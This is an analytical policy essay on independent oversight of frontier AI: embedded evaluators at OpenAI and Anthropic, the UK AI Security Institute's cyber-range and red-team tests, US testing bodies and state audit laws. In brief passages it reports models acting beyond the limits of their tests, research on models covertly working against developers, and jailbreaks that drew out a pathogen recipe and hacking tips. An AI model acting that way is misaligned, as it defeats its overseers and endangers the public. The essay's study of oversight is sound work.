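On 12 September Amodei promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same at his company. Such evaluators could watch a model being developed and question the people building it, which is much of what a safety department can do. They could not change the model or stop its release.

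Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic pays for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Other evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Faculty may do excellent work, but these ties make it hard for it to prove its independence.

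By 16 October Anthropic had also given six METR researchers employee-level access. Security specialists quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* disagreed about how much that would achieve. John Strand called it exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for. Jacob Krell thought it was better than nothing, but expected six people to spend most of their time keeping up with the company's documents.

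The companies and evaluators have also argued over publication. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control. Yet Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control on 5 October, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it sought only the removal of confidential information, not approval over whole reports.

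OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour | Narrower than METR proposed |
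| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, including during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions, so readers should learn that something is missing, though perhaps not what. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

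thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of Altman's pledge. The evaluators cannot read OpenAI's internal messages, and the company limits whom they may talk to. None of the four has the job of checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. All three dismissed researchers also see the terms as a retreat. OpenAI describes them as a balance between deep access, security and confidentiality, and wider access does carry risks. In August, OpenAI (2026) reported that two outside testing partners had found models acting beyond the intended limits of their tests.

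### The White House accord and self-policing

OpenAI presents the November agreements as part of its work under the White House accord, which executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord calls for outside audits and board oversight, as well as internal controls that cover training as well as deployment and ensure that models do not hack other systems.

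According to Kumari's *US AI accord*, the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and much of how it is tested. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. By early November the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

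Another set of voluntary principles followed on 4 December, when Britain's King Charles hosted executives from several AI companies. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that under these principles, developers and deployers share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". The principles are not meant to shape future regulation.

Critics quoted by CNBC compare these arrangements to asking the biggest banks to prevent a financial crisis. Defenders answer that companies have good reasons of their own to be careful. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg opposes industry-wide coordination on safety standards and argues that laboratories already have strong incentives to move at a safe pace. Strand makes the related point that a model going rogue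 is a business risk.

OpenAI's cancelled release supports the defenders of self-policing, because no legal order forced the company to give up the product. But companies have less incentive to police themselves when the harm falls on someone else, as it did in the Hugging Face and Australian incidents. The Australian government called the disclosure of the Australian incident inadequate and plans to require independent evaluation and rapid incident reporting, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). Self-policing seems to work best for problems that would embarrass or endanger the company itself, and it gives outsiders little assurance that they will hear about other problems.

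### University centres

Universities can offer expertise that AI companies do not pay for. Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory, for example, are research centres that the US Defense Department sponsors. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from AI developers. A proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) would have such centres test models' cyber abilities for the government, at an estimated cost of $30–75 million in the first year and $20–50 million a year after that. The testers would be separate from the companies but not from the government, and their reports would be classified.

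Academics without such an arrangement can publish more freely but see much less of what happens inside a company. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) scores companies on what they disclose. Its *OpenAI Transparency Report*, based on published documents about the models o3 and o4-mini, judged that OpenAI had not clearly stated how it acquired its training data. The researchers had no access to the company's internal information, so they could not find out how the data was acquired.

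Computing power is the other constraint. The AI Safety Fund's second round averaged a little under $500,000 per recipient, which can pay for a good set of test questions but not for training a frontier model to see how a fault develops. OpenAI has promised Apollo and Transluce computing power for their tests, but they had to accept its terms.

Universities can still improve the methods everyone else uses. Anka Reuel, a doctoral researcher at Stanford, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that people have not yet worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. She said results become even less reliable when the test covers several agents working together. Researchers can study much of that problem on smaller models, without a company's permission.

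## The United Kingdom: a large institute that depends on voluntary access

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has far more money than a university group, but it needs a company's permission to test an unreleased model. This requirement hardly mattered for most of its first three years, because the big developers cooperated. In September 2026, Anthropic withheld a new model from AISI, and later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked American companies to withhold others.

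### From taskforce to security institute

The institute grew out of a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled that the pace of development had surprised even the company heads, according to a New York Times profile of the institute that The Indian Express carried in May 2026. The UK government launched the institute in November 2023 with a broad remit, from bias and misinformation to the possibility of humanity losing control of AI.

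The name change in February 2025 nominally narrowed this. In *Letter AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025), then science secretary, wrote that "security" better reflected the focus on serious risks, and gave chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples. He did not list bias, misinformation or loss of control.

The institute kept working on loss of control, as Narayan, then a junior minister, told Parliament in March 2026 (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). It has also studied how chatbots change people's political opinions. Its two directors gave its strongest warning so far in a November 2026 letter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. They wrote that AI's capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control it, though they were highly uncertain about this (De Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security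 Institute*, 2026). They also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times (*Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

The new name may be a better guide to who gets to see the institute's work. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, treats the move from "safety" to "security" as a sign of securitisation, in which a small circle takes decisions with less of the usual debate and disclosure. Some evidence supports this view. The institute publishes research, but it shares much of its work only with certain government agencies and companies, and its interim director in May 2026 had come from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained as chair of the parliamentary committee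 that the institute had left a request to meet unconfirmed for almost two months. The institute may just have been busy, but the delay is worrying because no statute obliges it to explain itself.

Burnham abolished the institute's parent department on his first day in office in July 2026. The institute moved to the Cabinet Office, which serves the prime minister, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes*. Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reports that the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random. The institute is now closer to the prime minister, who can act on its findings, but its standing depends more on how much the prime minister cares about AI.

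### Money and staff

Published figures for the institute's funding cover different periods. The New York Times put its total government backing at £360 million, or about $480 million. The Associated Press comparison with the American centre, also carried in WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, implies an annual budget of roughly $80 million, or £60 million at the same exchange rate. At £60 million a year, £360 million would last six years, so it is almost certainly a multi-year total. That roughly fits the 2023 promise to fund the work for the rest of the decade.

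In October 2026, ministers announced a further £120 million, which would bring the total to £480 million if the earlier figure included none of it. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) mentions another £500 million in the Budget, but that sum also pays for cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, so only part of it can be the institute's.

The institute had about 100 employees in May 2026. Apart from senior leaders, they could earn at most £145,000 a year, and many had given up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. Even if all 100 earned the maximum, salaries would total £14.5 million, about a quarter of the implied annual budget. The rest presumably goes on computing, contractors and grants. A larger budget therefore won't necessarily lead to more testers unless the government also raises the pay limit or keeps finding people willing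 to accept it.

### Testing Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but decided not to release it publicly, because it feared that the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. The British institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing. It received the model under a voluntary agreement, as it does with other large developers. Under these agreements, its staff can use a model but do not learn how the developer trained it.

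The staff tested Mythos Preview on a cyber range, a simulated computer network that testers can attack safely. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* describes the range, called The Last Ones, as small and weakly defended. A complete attack has 32 steps and would usually take a skilled human hacker 20 hours. The institute reported that Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of its ten attempts.

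Ten attempts is a small sample. A model that succeeds three times in ten could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, using the usual 95% confidence interval. Small differences in reliability also have a large effect on long attacks. Suppose, unrealistically, that the steps are equally hard and independent, and that a failure at any step ends the attempt. A model that gets each step right 96% of the time will complete all 32 in about 27% of attempts (0.96^32), and one that gets each step right 99% of the time will do so in about 72%. A model that is only slightly more reliable can therefore suddenly look much more dangerous, so a low completion rate should not reassure anyone for long.

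The institute published its findings six days after Anthropic's announcement, and security experts cited them widely. Anthropic's use of them is harder to trace. The company had already announced that it would restrict the model, so the published results cannot have prompted that decision, though private ones may have influenced it. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a British minister later telling the House of Lords that the institute had used its early access to Mythos and a sister model, Fable, to identify risks in advance, but this does not show which risks Anthropic fixed.

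The institute's red-teaming illustrates the exchange. In 2026, four of its experts asked a chatbot for the ingredients of anthrax, and it refused. After they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts, it produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. The team also got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot after about six hours. Xander Davies, who leads the team, said companies try to fix such problems and then report back. The institute has found major gaps in every leading model it has tested, which suggests the fixes address particular attacks more than the general weakness.

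### A test that took five months to build

The Last Ones soon became too easy, so the institute built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The range has much stronger defences and no planted way in. A model starts with network access but no login details, and has to obtain a stored form of the administrator's password from the research section.

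On 1 December 2026 the institute reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had succeeded in every completed run on its hardened cyber range, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). One run took just over five hours. The models formed hypotheses about the defences, ran experiments and built their own tools, behaviour the institute had not seen on its earlier ranges.

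The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, and that a model solved it the first time the institute used it. Henry de Zoete, one of the directors, had expected it to last much longer. If models can beat tests in hours that take months to build, an institute will spend much of its time making replacements, and extra funding only partly solves that problem. This is also a fair reason to share the work of building tests with other institutes, provided that they do not all end up with the same blind spots.

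The institute called its results "a floor, not a ceiling", because better tools or a human guide could help the models do more. That is reasonable, but some features of the test made the models' task easier. Nobody was defending the network, and the institute had switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' main protections. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected services more easily than the designers intended. The National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British organisations on such attacks, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

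According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*, OpenAI said that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the public version had stricter safeguards against risky cyber requests. In this case, the institute got early access to the model and gave its findings to Prime Minister Burnham before publishing them.

### The dispute over access

In June 2026, the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, citing an undisclosed security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours, according to the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) from Senator Gillibrand's office. Negotiations over restoring access lasted 18 days. The order was aimed at users in general, not the British institute, but it was the first sign of how quickly Washington could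 cut off foreign access.

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved partners only, and the Financial Times reported that the British institute had not received it. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of testing before a release, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The institute confirmed that it had no access in a letter to a parliamentary committee that month, writing that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had the model. De Zoete added that his staff had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, so the institute had not lost access to every new American model.

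On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until the American government had reviewed them. Politico cited a senior American official and another person familiar with the matter, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* says the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. OpenAI declined to comment, and the British government said only that the institute continued to work closely with the United States and the companies.

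The request quite likely happened, since three people on both sides of the Atlantic reported it, though all spoke anonymously. The reason for Anthropic's decision about Mythos 5.1 is less certain because the company did not explain it publicly. Anthropic may have been following the White House's wishes or making its own commercial choice. The accounts also differ on whether the policy was new. An American official told Politico that it had applied to every new frontier model, while Bloomberg called it a change. Both could be partly right if American officials had always tested first but had previously finished in time for the British to test before release.

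The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed its decision after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, by then minister for AI (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). The next day Narayan said on the record that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes him saying that the government had worked with Washington and the laboratories "to retain access". A Reuters report in The Indian Express notes that ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely.

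Gemini 4 Argon was a convenient example because the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, not Google. Narayan did not list the other models, and his statement does not establish that the institute ever received Mythos 5.1. The December tests are better evidence that access to OpenAI's models continued. For Anthropic, the latest public statement is vaguer. In a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) declined to give a parliamentary committee the unredacted version of a METR report on Anthropic, and wrote that the company valued its work with the institute on the safety of its models.

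In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) say that access returned after 17 days. That is exactly the time between Politico's report and The Telegraph's, but the institute went without Mythos 5.1 for longer.

Britain could pass a law requiring developers to submit models for testing, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that only legislation would change the present arrangement. Such a law would help against a reluctant company but much less against the American government, because a company facing contradictory orders from London and Washington would probably obey the government of the country where it has its headquarters and most of its computers. Narayan seemed to accept this, saying that when a country relies on someone else's technology, "you have to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any ...".

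The institute can partly fall back on open-weight models, which anyone can download and test. AISI found that two leading ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Testing open models would give some idea of what closed models could do, but only after the closed models had been in use for months.

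Cavanaugh and Camilleri also recommend that the institute do more work that doesn't require early access. For example, it could set requirements for private testing firms and leave Britain's accreditation service to certify those that meet them. This would be useful, but a developer could still refuse access to a certified firm, just as it can to the institute.

### The Alignment Project

Through its Alignment Project, the institute also funds outside research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably act as people intend. It awarded the first grants in February 2026, to 60 projects in eight countries, according to DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. About £27 million was available, an average of at most £450,000 per project. Recipients can also get computing power and advice from the institute's scientists.

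This is unusual for a national body, since countries are tempted to free-ride on each other's research. Britain shares the cost with Australia's safety institute, a Canadian research organisation and several philanthropic funds. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also support the project, and OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total.

The industry money probably poses little threat to the independence of the institute's research. The grants pay for new methods, not evaluations of the donors' products, and companies have good reasons to want alignment research to succeed. Most of the advisory board are academics, though one member works at Google DeepMind. The money could still influence the choice of topics, because a company might be more willing to fund better ways to train a model than research showing that nobody should train it yet. Keeping donors out of decisions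 on individual grants would remove much of this risk.

The greater risk is to the institute's testing, because after a harsh report it could now lose a grant partner as well as access to the next model. No one has shown that this has softened a report, and the Zero Energy results were unflattering to OpenAI, but each additional tie to a developer increases the temptation to soften one.

Some of the ties are personal. Hogarth sold his stake in Anthropic after joining the institute, at considerable cost to himself. Sunak, by contrast, applied for official advice on becoming a senior adviser to Anthropic, according to the UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a senior job at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a government research agency that also backs the Alignment Project. In September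 2026 Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked ministers what assessment of conflicts of interest they had made beforehand, and whether any conflict would be too serious for Clifford to manage by recusing himself from particular decisions.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri have a more practical objection to the institute funding research. They think it should use its scarce technical staff where it adds something unique, and reading grant applications and mentoring recipients takes time from people who could be testing models. But £27 million would not pay for 60 extra research teams at the institute, and many good researchers do not want to move to London or join the civil service. The project seems worthwhile as long as others can do most of the administration.

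### The AI Biosecurity Lab

In October 2026 the government announced a second, more specialised body, the AI Biosecurity Lab, with £100 million in funding. The AI Security Institute tests whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The new lab will use AI to detect and track biological threats, according to The Straits Times. There is a decent case for separating the two jobs because they require different equipment and partners. Tracking outbreaks, for example, requires biological data and links to health services.

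They will still have to work together. If the institute finds that a model makes a particular pathogen easier to produce, the lab should know to look for it. If the lab detects something suspicious, the institute could check whether current models would have helped to make it. Both will also want to hire from the small number of biologists who understand AI.

The lab will depend on AI companies even more directly than the institute does. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are to provide up to £200 million in credits for using their models, twice the government's own contribution (the article gives the sums in euros, but they match the government's figures in pounds). Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a life sciences company, are also partners. The credits probably cost the companies less than their face value, and the lab can spend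 them only on those companies' models. If the lab had been relying on Mythos 5 in June, the American order would have shut down part of its work within hours. The lab would be wise to keep some tools that it can run on its own computers.

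## The United States: a small federal centre and state audit laws

In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce, which houses the federal testing centre, issued the order that took Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models offline. The centre's staff had apparently tested the model only days earlier. But according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, their findings had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle among cabinet members, White House staff and business leaders. The centre has skilled testers, but nobody in government or industry has to listen to them. Several states have written binding rules for the same developers, but these states have no laboratory of their own.

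### Three names and no statute

The centre began under the Biden administration as the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST. It tested advanced models, wrote guidance on their safety and reached voluntary testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The administration set it up without waiting for legislation from Congress, which was faster but also meant the next administration could change it quickly.

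In June 2025 the new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The centre kept its relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic, but its mandate became more focused on national interests. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes it as the industry's main point of contact in the federal government. Under the president's AI Action Plan, it must also evaluate Chinese frontier models and look for foreign influence in them.

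The centre's DeepSeek evaluation, a good example of what it published in this period, compared three models from the Chinese company with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Under a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, while the American models complied with 8%. Lutnick announced the results by claiming that "American AI dominates". A business choosing a model could still use the jailbreak figures, but other governments may be slower to trust a tester whose minister presents its work this way.

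The third name followed Trump's order of 29 September, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which told agencies to replace "AI" with "super intelligence" but did not require them to change older documents or contracts. A week earlier Trump had told the UN General Assembly that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. He also gave his science adviser 60 days to propose a definition of super intelligence for Congress to put into law. Researchers usually use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people, but in federal documents the term now also covers ordinary chatbots.

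The new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), seems to have changed little by itself. The order gave the centre no powers and did not change its agreements with developers. One research agreement, which the government and Scale AI announced in February 2025, has lasted through all three names. It produced its first benchmark, the DualChem chemistry test, in October 2026. The government chose the subject, according to FedScoop.

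### Money, staff and directors

An Associated Press report carried by ABC News on 8 November 2026 gives the centre's allocation as $10 million a year. Transformer put the centre's 2026 funding at about $15 million, because it also counted half of a $10 million loan that a federal technology fund had spread over two years. This largely explains why the Associated Press found that the British institute had eight times as much money, while Transformer found almost six times as much. Transformer adds that the British institute has more than three times the staff. The British institute had about 100 employees, so the American centre probably has around 30.

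A centre able to handle the most serious risks would cost much more. The Federation of American Scientists' 2025 proposal, *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, estimates $155–275 million to set one up and $67–155 million a year to run it. Some of that would pay for secure computers, because certain tests require direct access to a model's weights and the centre would have to hold a copy that foreign spies would want to steal. The proposal cites an estimate of 128 to 512 advanced chips, far fewer than the 16,000 Meta used to train one of its Llama models. Protecting the computers from a hostile government would be harder than obtaining them.

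The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. The centre has had no permanent director since, and the head of NIST is doing both jobs.

These problems may have affected the testing. OpenAI's published safety documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute but none found by the American centre. The comparison may be a little unfair, since companies need not publish everything government testers tell them. Transformer also reports that the centre has some of the best technical staff in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning models.

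### When the centre stopped publishing

The accounts of when publication stopped differ mainly because they date different events. The Associated Press says that in August Congress began asking about the missing reports. A Wall Street Journal article from 10 June, carried by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, says that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models. The halt was to apply while agencies carried out an executive order that Trump had signed the week before. Transformer also dates the halt to June, so publication almost certainly stopped then.

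The centre kept testing models and working with other agencies. White House officials had it remove a notice from May about its agreements to work with Microsoft, Google and xAI. This did not necessarily end the agreements, but outsiders could no longer tell whether they were in force.

If the halt was meant to end once agencies had carried out the order, it has lasted longer than expected. Officials finished the order's main product, a testing framework, by early August, but the Associated Press reported in November that the centre was still not publishing its research.

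In October the centre issued guidance on handling incidents during AI training and evaluation, and NIST is taking comments on the centre's draft uplift guidance until 22 February 2027. These documents help others test models or respond to incidents. Neither includes results for a particular model, which the centre used to publish. Scale AI published its DualChem results, but a company's account of its own benchmark is a weak substitute for a government assessment.

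### Closer to the White House

Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the centre's staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that the administration will politicise findings on matters such as bioweapons, or tone them down to please the technology industry. Others think working closer to the president could give the centre more standing and perhaps more money.

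A testing body close to a head of government can still publish unwelcome results. Britain moved its institute to the Cabinet Office in July, and it has since published results that were awkward for OpenAI. The American centre is in a weaker position because the White House had already removed one of its directors and stopped its reports. An informal arrangement may also leave no record of who asked for a finding to change. The hoped-for money had not arrived by November, when the centre's allocation was $10 million, the same as in mid-2025.

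A law could give the centre some protection. One bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write its current duties into law and raise its funding to $20 million, the most that House appropriators would allow. A more ambitious draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million and move the centre out of NIST. The centre would license private organisations to audit models. A developer would have to hire one of these auditors, but could ignore its recommendations.

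Even the smaller bill would make it harder for an administration to abolish the centre or rewrite its mission. It would offer less protection against ordinary political pressure, since officials could still leave the director's job empty or hold back a report.

### A secret test for hacking ability

The order behind the publishing halt is Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June. It created a voluntary framework for testing how well models can carry out cyberattacks. A White House official said that agencies had completed the framework by its deadline, as Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reported on 4 August. The government has not published it, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains the process that the order sets out:

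1. Security agencies develop a classified benchmark for advanced cyber capabilities.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence, decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. The government asks the developer for access to a covered model for up to 30 days.
4. The developer then releases the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, before releasing it more widely.

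It is reasonable to keep the benchmark secret, because developers could train for a published test, as with DualChem, and attackers might learn something from the questions. But the NSA director both helps set the standard and makes the final decision under it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. The federation proposes that independent research centres with security clearance check the work.

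There is less reason to keep the choice of trusted partners secret. A company with early access to a powerful model can find holes in its own systems before attackers do, and may gain an advantage over its competitors. The order sets no public criteria for choosing these companies, so a firm that is not chosen cannot tell why. The federation would have NIST publish criteria based on what a company does, which should not require revealing anything about the benchmark.

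The framework also covers only hacking. A model that is mediocre at hacking could still give useful advice on making a pathogen, and the NSA's test would not identify it. The centre's work on biological and chemical risks therefore remains necessary even if the NSA does its part well.

Some officials complained that the order had given a new group work that the centre was already doing. The Journal also noted that a White House security memo discussed AI threats without giving the centre a role. But the centre does work with the security agencies. According to ExecutiveGov, it wrote October's incident guidance with the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect American networks. The partnership makes sense because the NSA knows classified attack methods and the centre has years of practice in testing models. The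 public loses out if the centre also adopts the NSA's secrecy. Foreign testers may lose out too, since the White House reportedly wanted to finish its own review before the British institute saw new models.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced another body, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate federal policy on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology chief Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The force answers to Trump and his chief of staff and has 120 days to report on the risks of AI and the possible downsides of regulating it too heavily.

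The committee consists of senior officials and does no testing, so it cannot replace the centre. It could still change a good deal, because its reported charter includes the question of whether AI laboratories should have to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get round their safeguards. The October guidance only recommends that developers do so. A legal duty would have been useful over the summer, when the public learned of some incidents only months later.

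Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, told the Associated Press that appointments such as Clayton's and Michael's treat model safety as a national security matter and overshadow privacy, consumer protection and civil rights. The force's report is supposed to cover civil liberties, and Ferguson's agency protects consumers, so these concerns may be less neglected than Toh fears. But intelligence and defence officials are used to working in secret, and the Pentagon also wants to use the models.

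Two Democrats in Congress, Lori Trahan and Josh Gottheimer, had more basic doubts. Trahan said that the force had no durable strategy backed by congressional authority, and Gottheimer asked whether it would produce real protections or only publicity. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) interprets the autumn measures, including the voluntary accord with six companies, as a move away from the scrutiny that the June order had promised. That interpretation seems fair for now, but the force's report, due in early 2027, will be better evidence of what the administration intends.

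### Who checks whom in the states

New York, California and Illinois have approached the problem from the legal side. Their measures differ mainly in who does the checking.

New York relies on public officials for oversight. Its RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers of frontier models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. It also creates an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. The department has long experience of examining powerful companies but much less experience of AI, so the office will need to hire people who can judge whether a safety plan is sound.

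Illinois relies on private auditors. SB 315 requires large developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. Unlike an evaluator, the auditor mainly checks whether the company has followed the law and its own safety framework, and may never test the model. A company could pass with a weak framework that it follows carefully. But the audit would catch a company that promises strong safeguards and then skips them, which is hard for outsiders to see now.

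If developers pay their own auditors, somebody needs to check the auditors too. As introduced in 2025, California's AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol on a state register and given the public a way to report misconduct by them. A register makes it harder for an auditor with a bad record to start again with new clients, though it cannot make an auditor competent.

Under the original version of SB 813, another California bill from 2025, the attorney general would approve private organisations to set standards and certify models. A developer with a certified model would gain a defence against some lawsuits over harm. This might attract companies that would otherwise refuse an audit, but it would also give them a strong reason to choose a lenient certifier, because the certificate could cause the victim of a harmful model to lose in court. The attorney general would therefore have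 to be willing to remove certifiers that approved models too readily.

California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, is already in force. None of these measures gives a state the staff or classified information to test a frontier model as the federal centre can. Unlike the centre, though, a state can penalise a company that fails to report.

### Reverse federalism

OpenAI wants Congress to take over this work from the states. Its policy paper *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026) calls the idea "reverse federalism". States try out rules, Congress adopts those that win general support, and the federal law then preempts (overrides) state laws on the same risks. States could still legislate on subjects such as child protection, electricity and AI education.

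The federal law would include annual audits, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. It would also require the most capable models to be evaluated at the federal centre before public release, once the centre had the staff. The centre could recommend changes but could not block a release. The developer would publish the findings and explain how it had responded. This is more than any of the three states requires, and it would guarantee the centre access to new models for the first time.

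The plan's deadlines are a weak point. If the centre failed to finish an evaluation within a period set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty, even if the centre was late because it lacked staff or computers. OpenAI reasonably fears open-ended delays, but a centre with about 30 people would probably miss some deadlines if it received several frontier models in the same month. Congress could then weaken the requirement by keeping the budget small, without voting to repeal it. OpenAI does ask for proper funding first, and the proposal depends heavily on Congress agreeing to that.

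The case for a single national rule is fairly strong. The worst risks are the same in Ohio as in New York, and Ohio cannot do much about them alone. The federal government also has classified information and secure facilities that no state can match. Developers would save money by preparing one set of documents, though the present burden is easy to exaggerate. New York requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours and California usually within 15 days, so a company that meets New York's deadline will normally meet California's too. The burden would become serious if states imposed conflicting requirements, or if dozens each required a separate audit.

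The timing is harder to defend, because New York's law has not yet taken effect and nobody will carry out an audit under the Illinois law until 2028. OpenAI argues that the state laws show a consensus on the main rules. Their texts do have a lot in common, but that is little evidence that the rules work. If Congress overrode these laws now, it would end them before seeing their results, and it would be copying rules that might need correcting.

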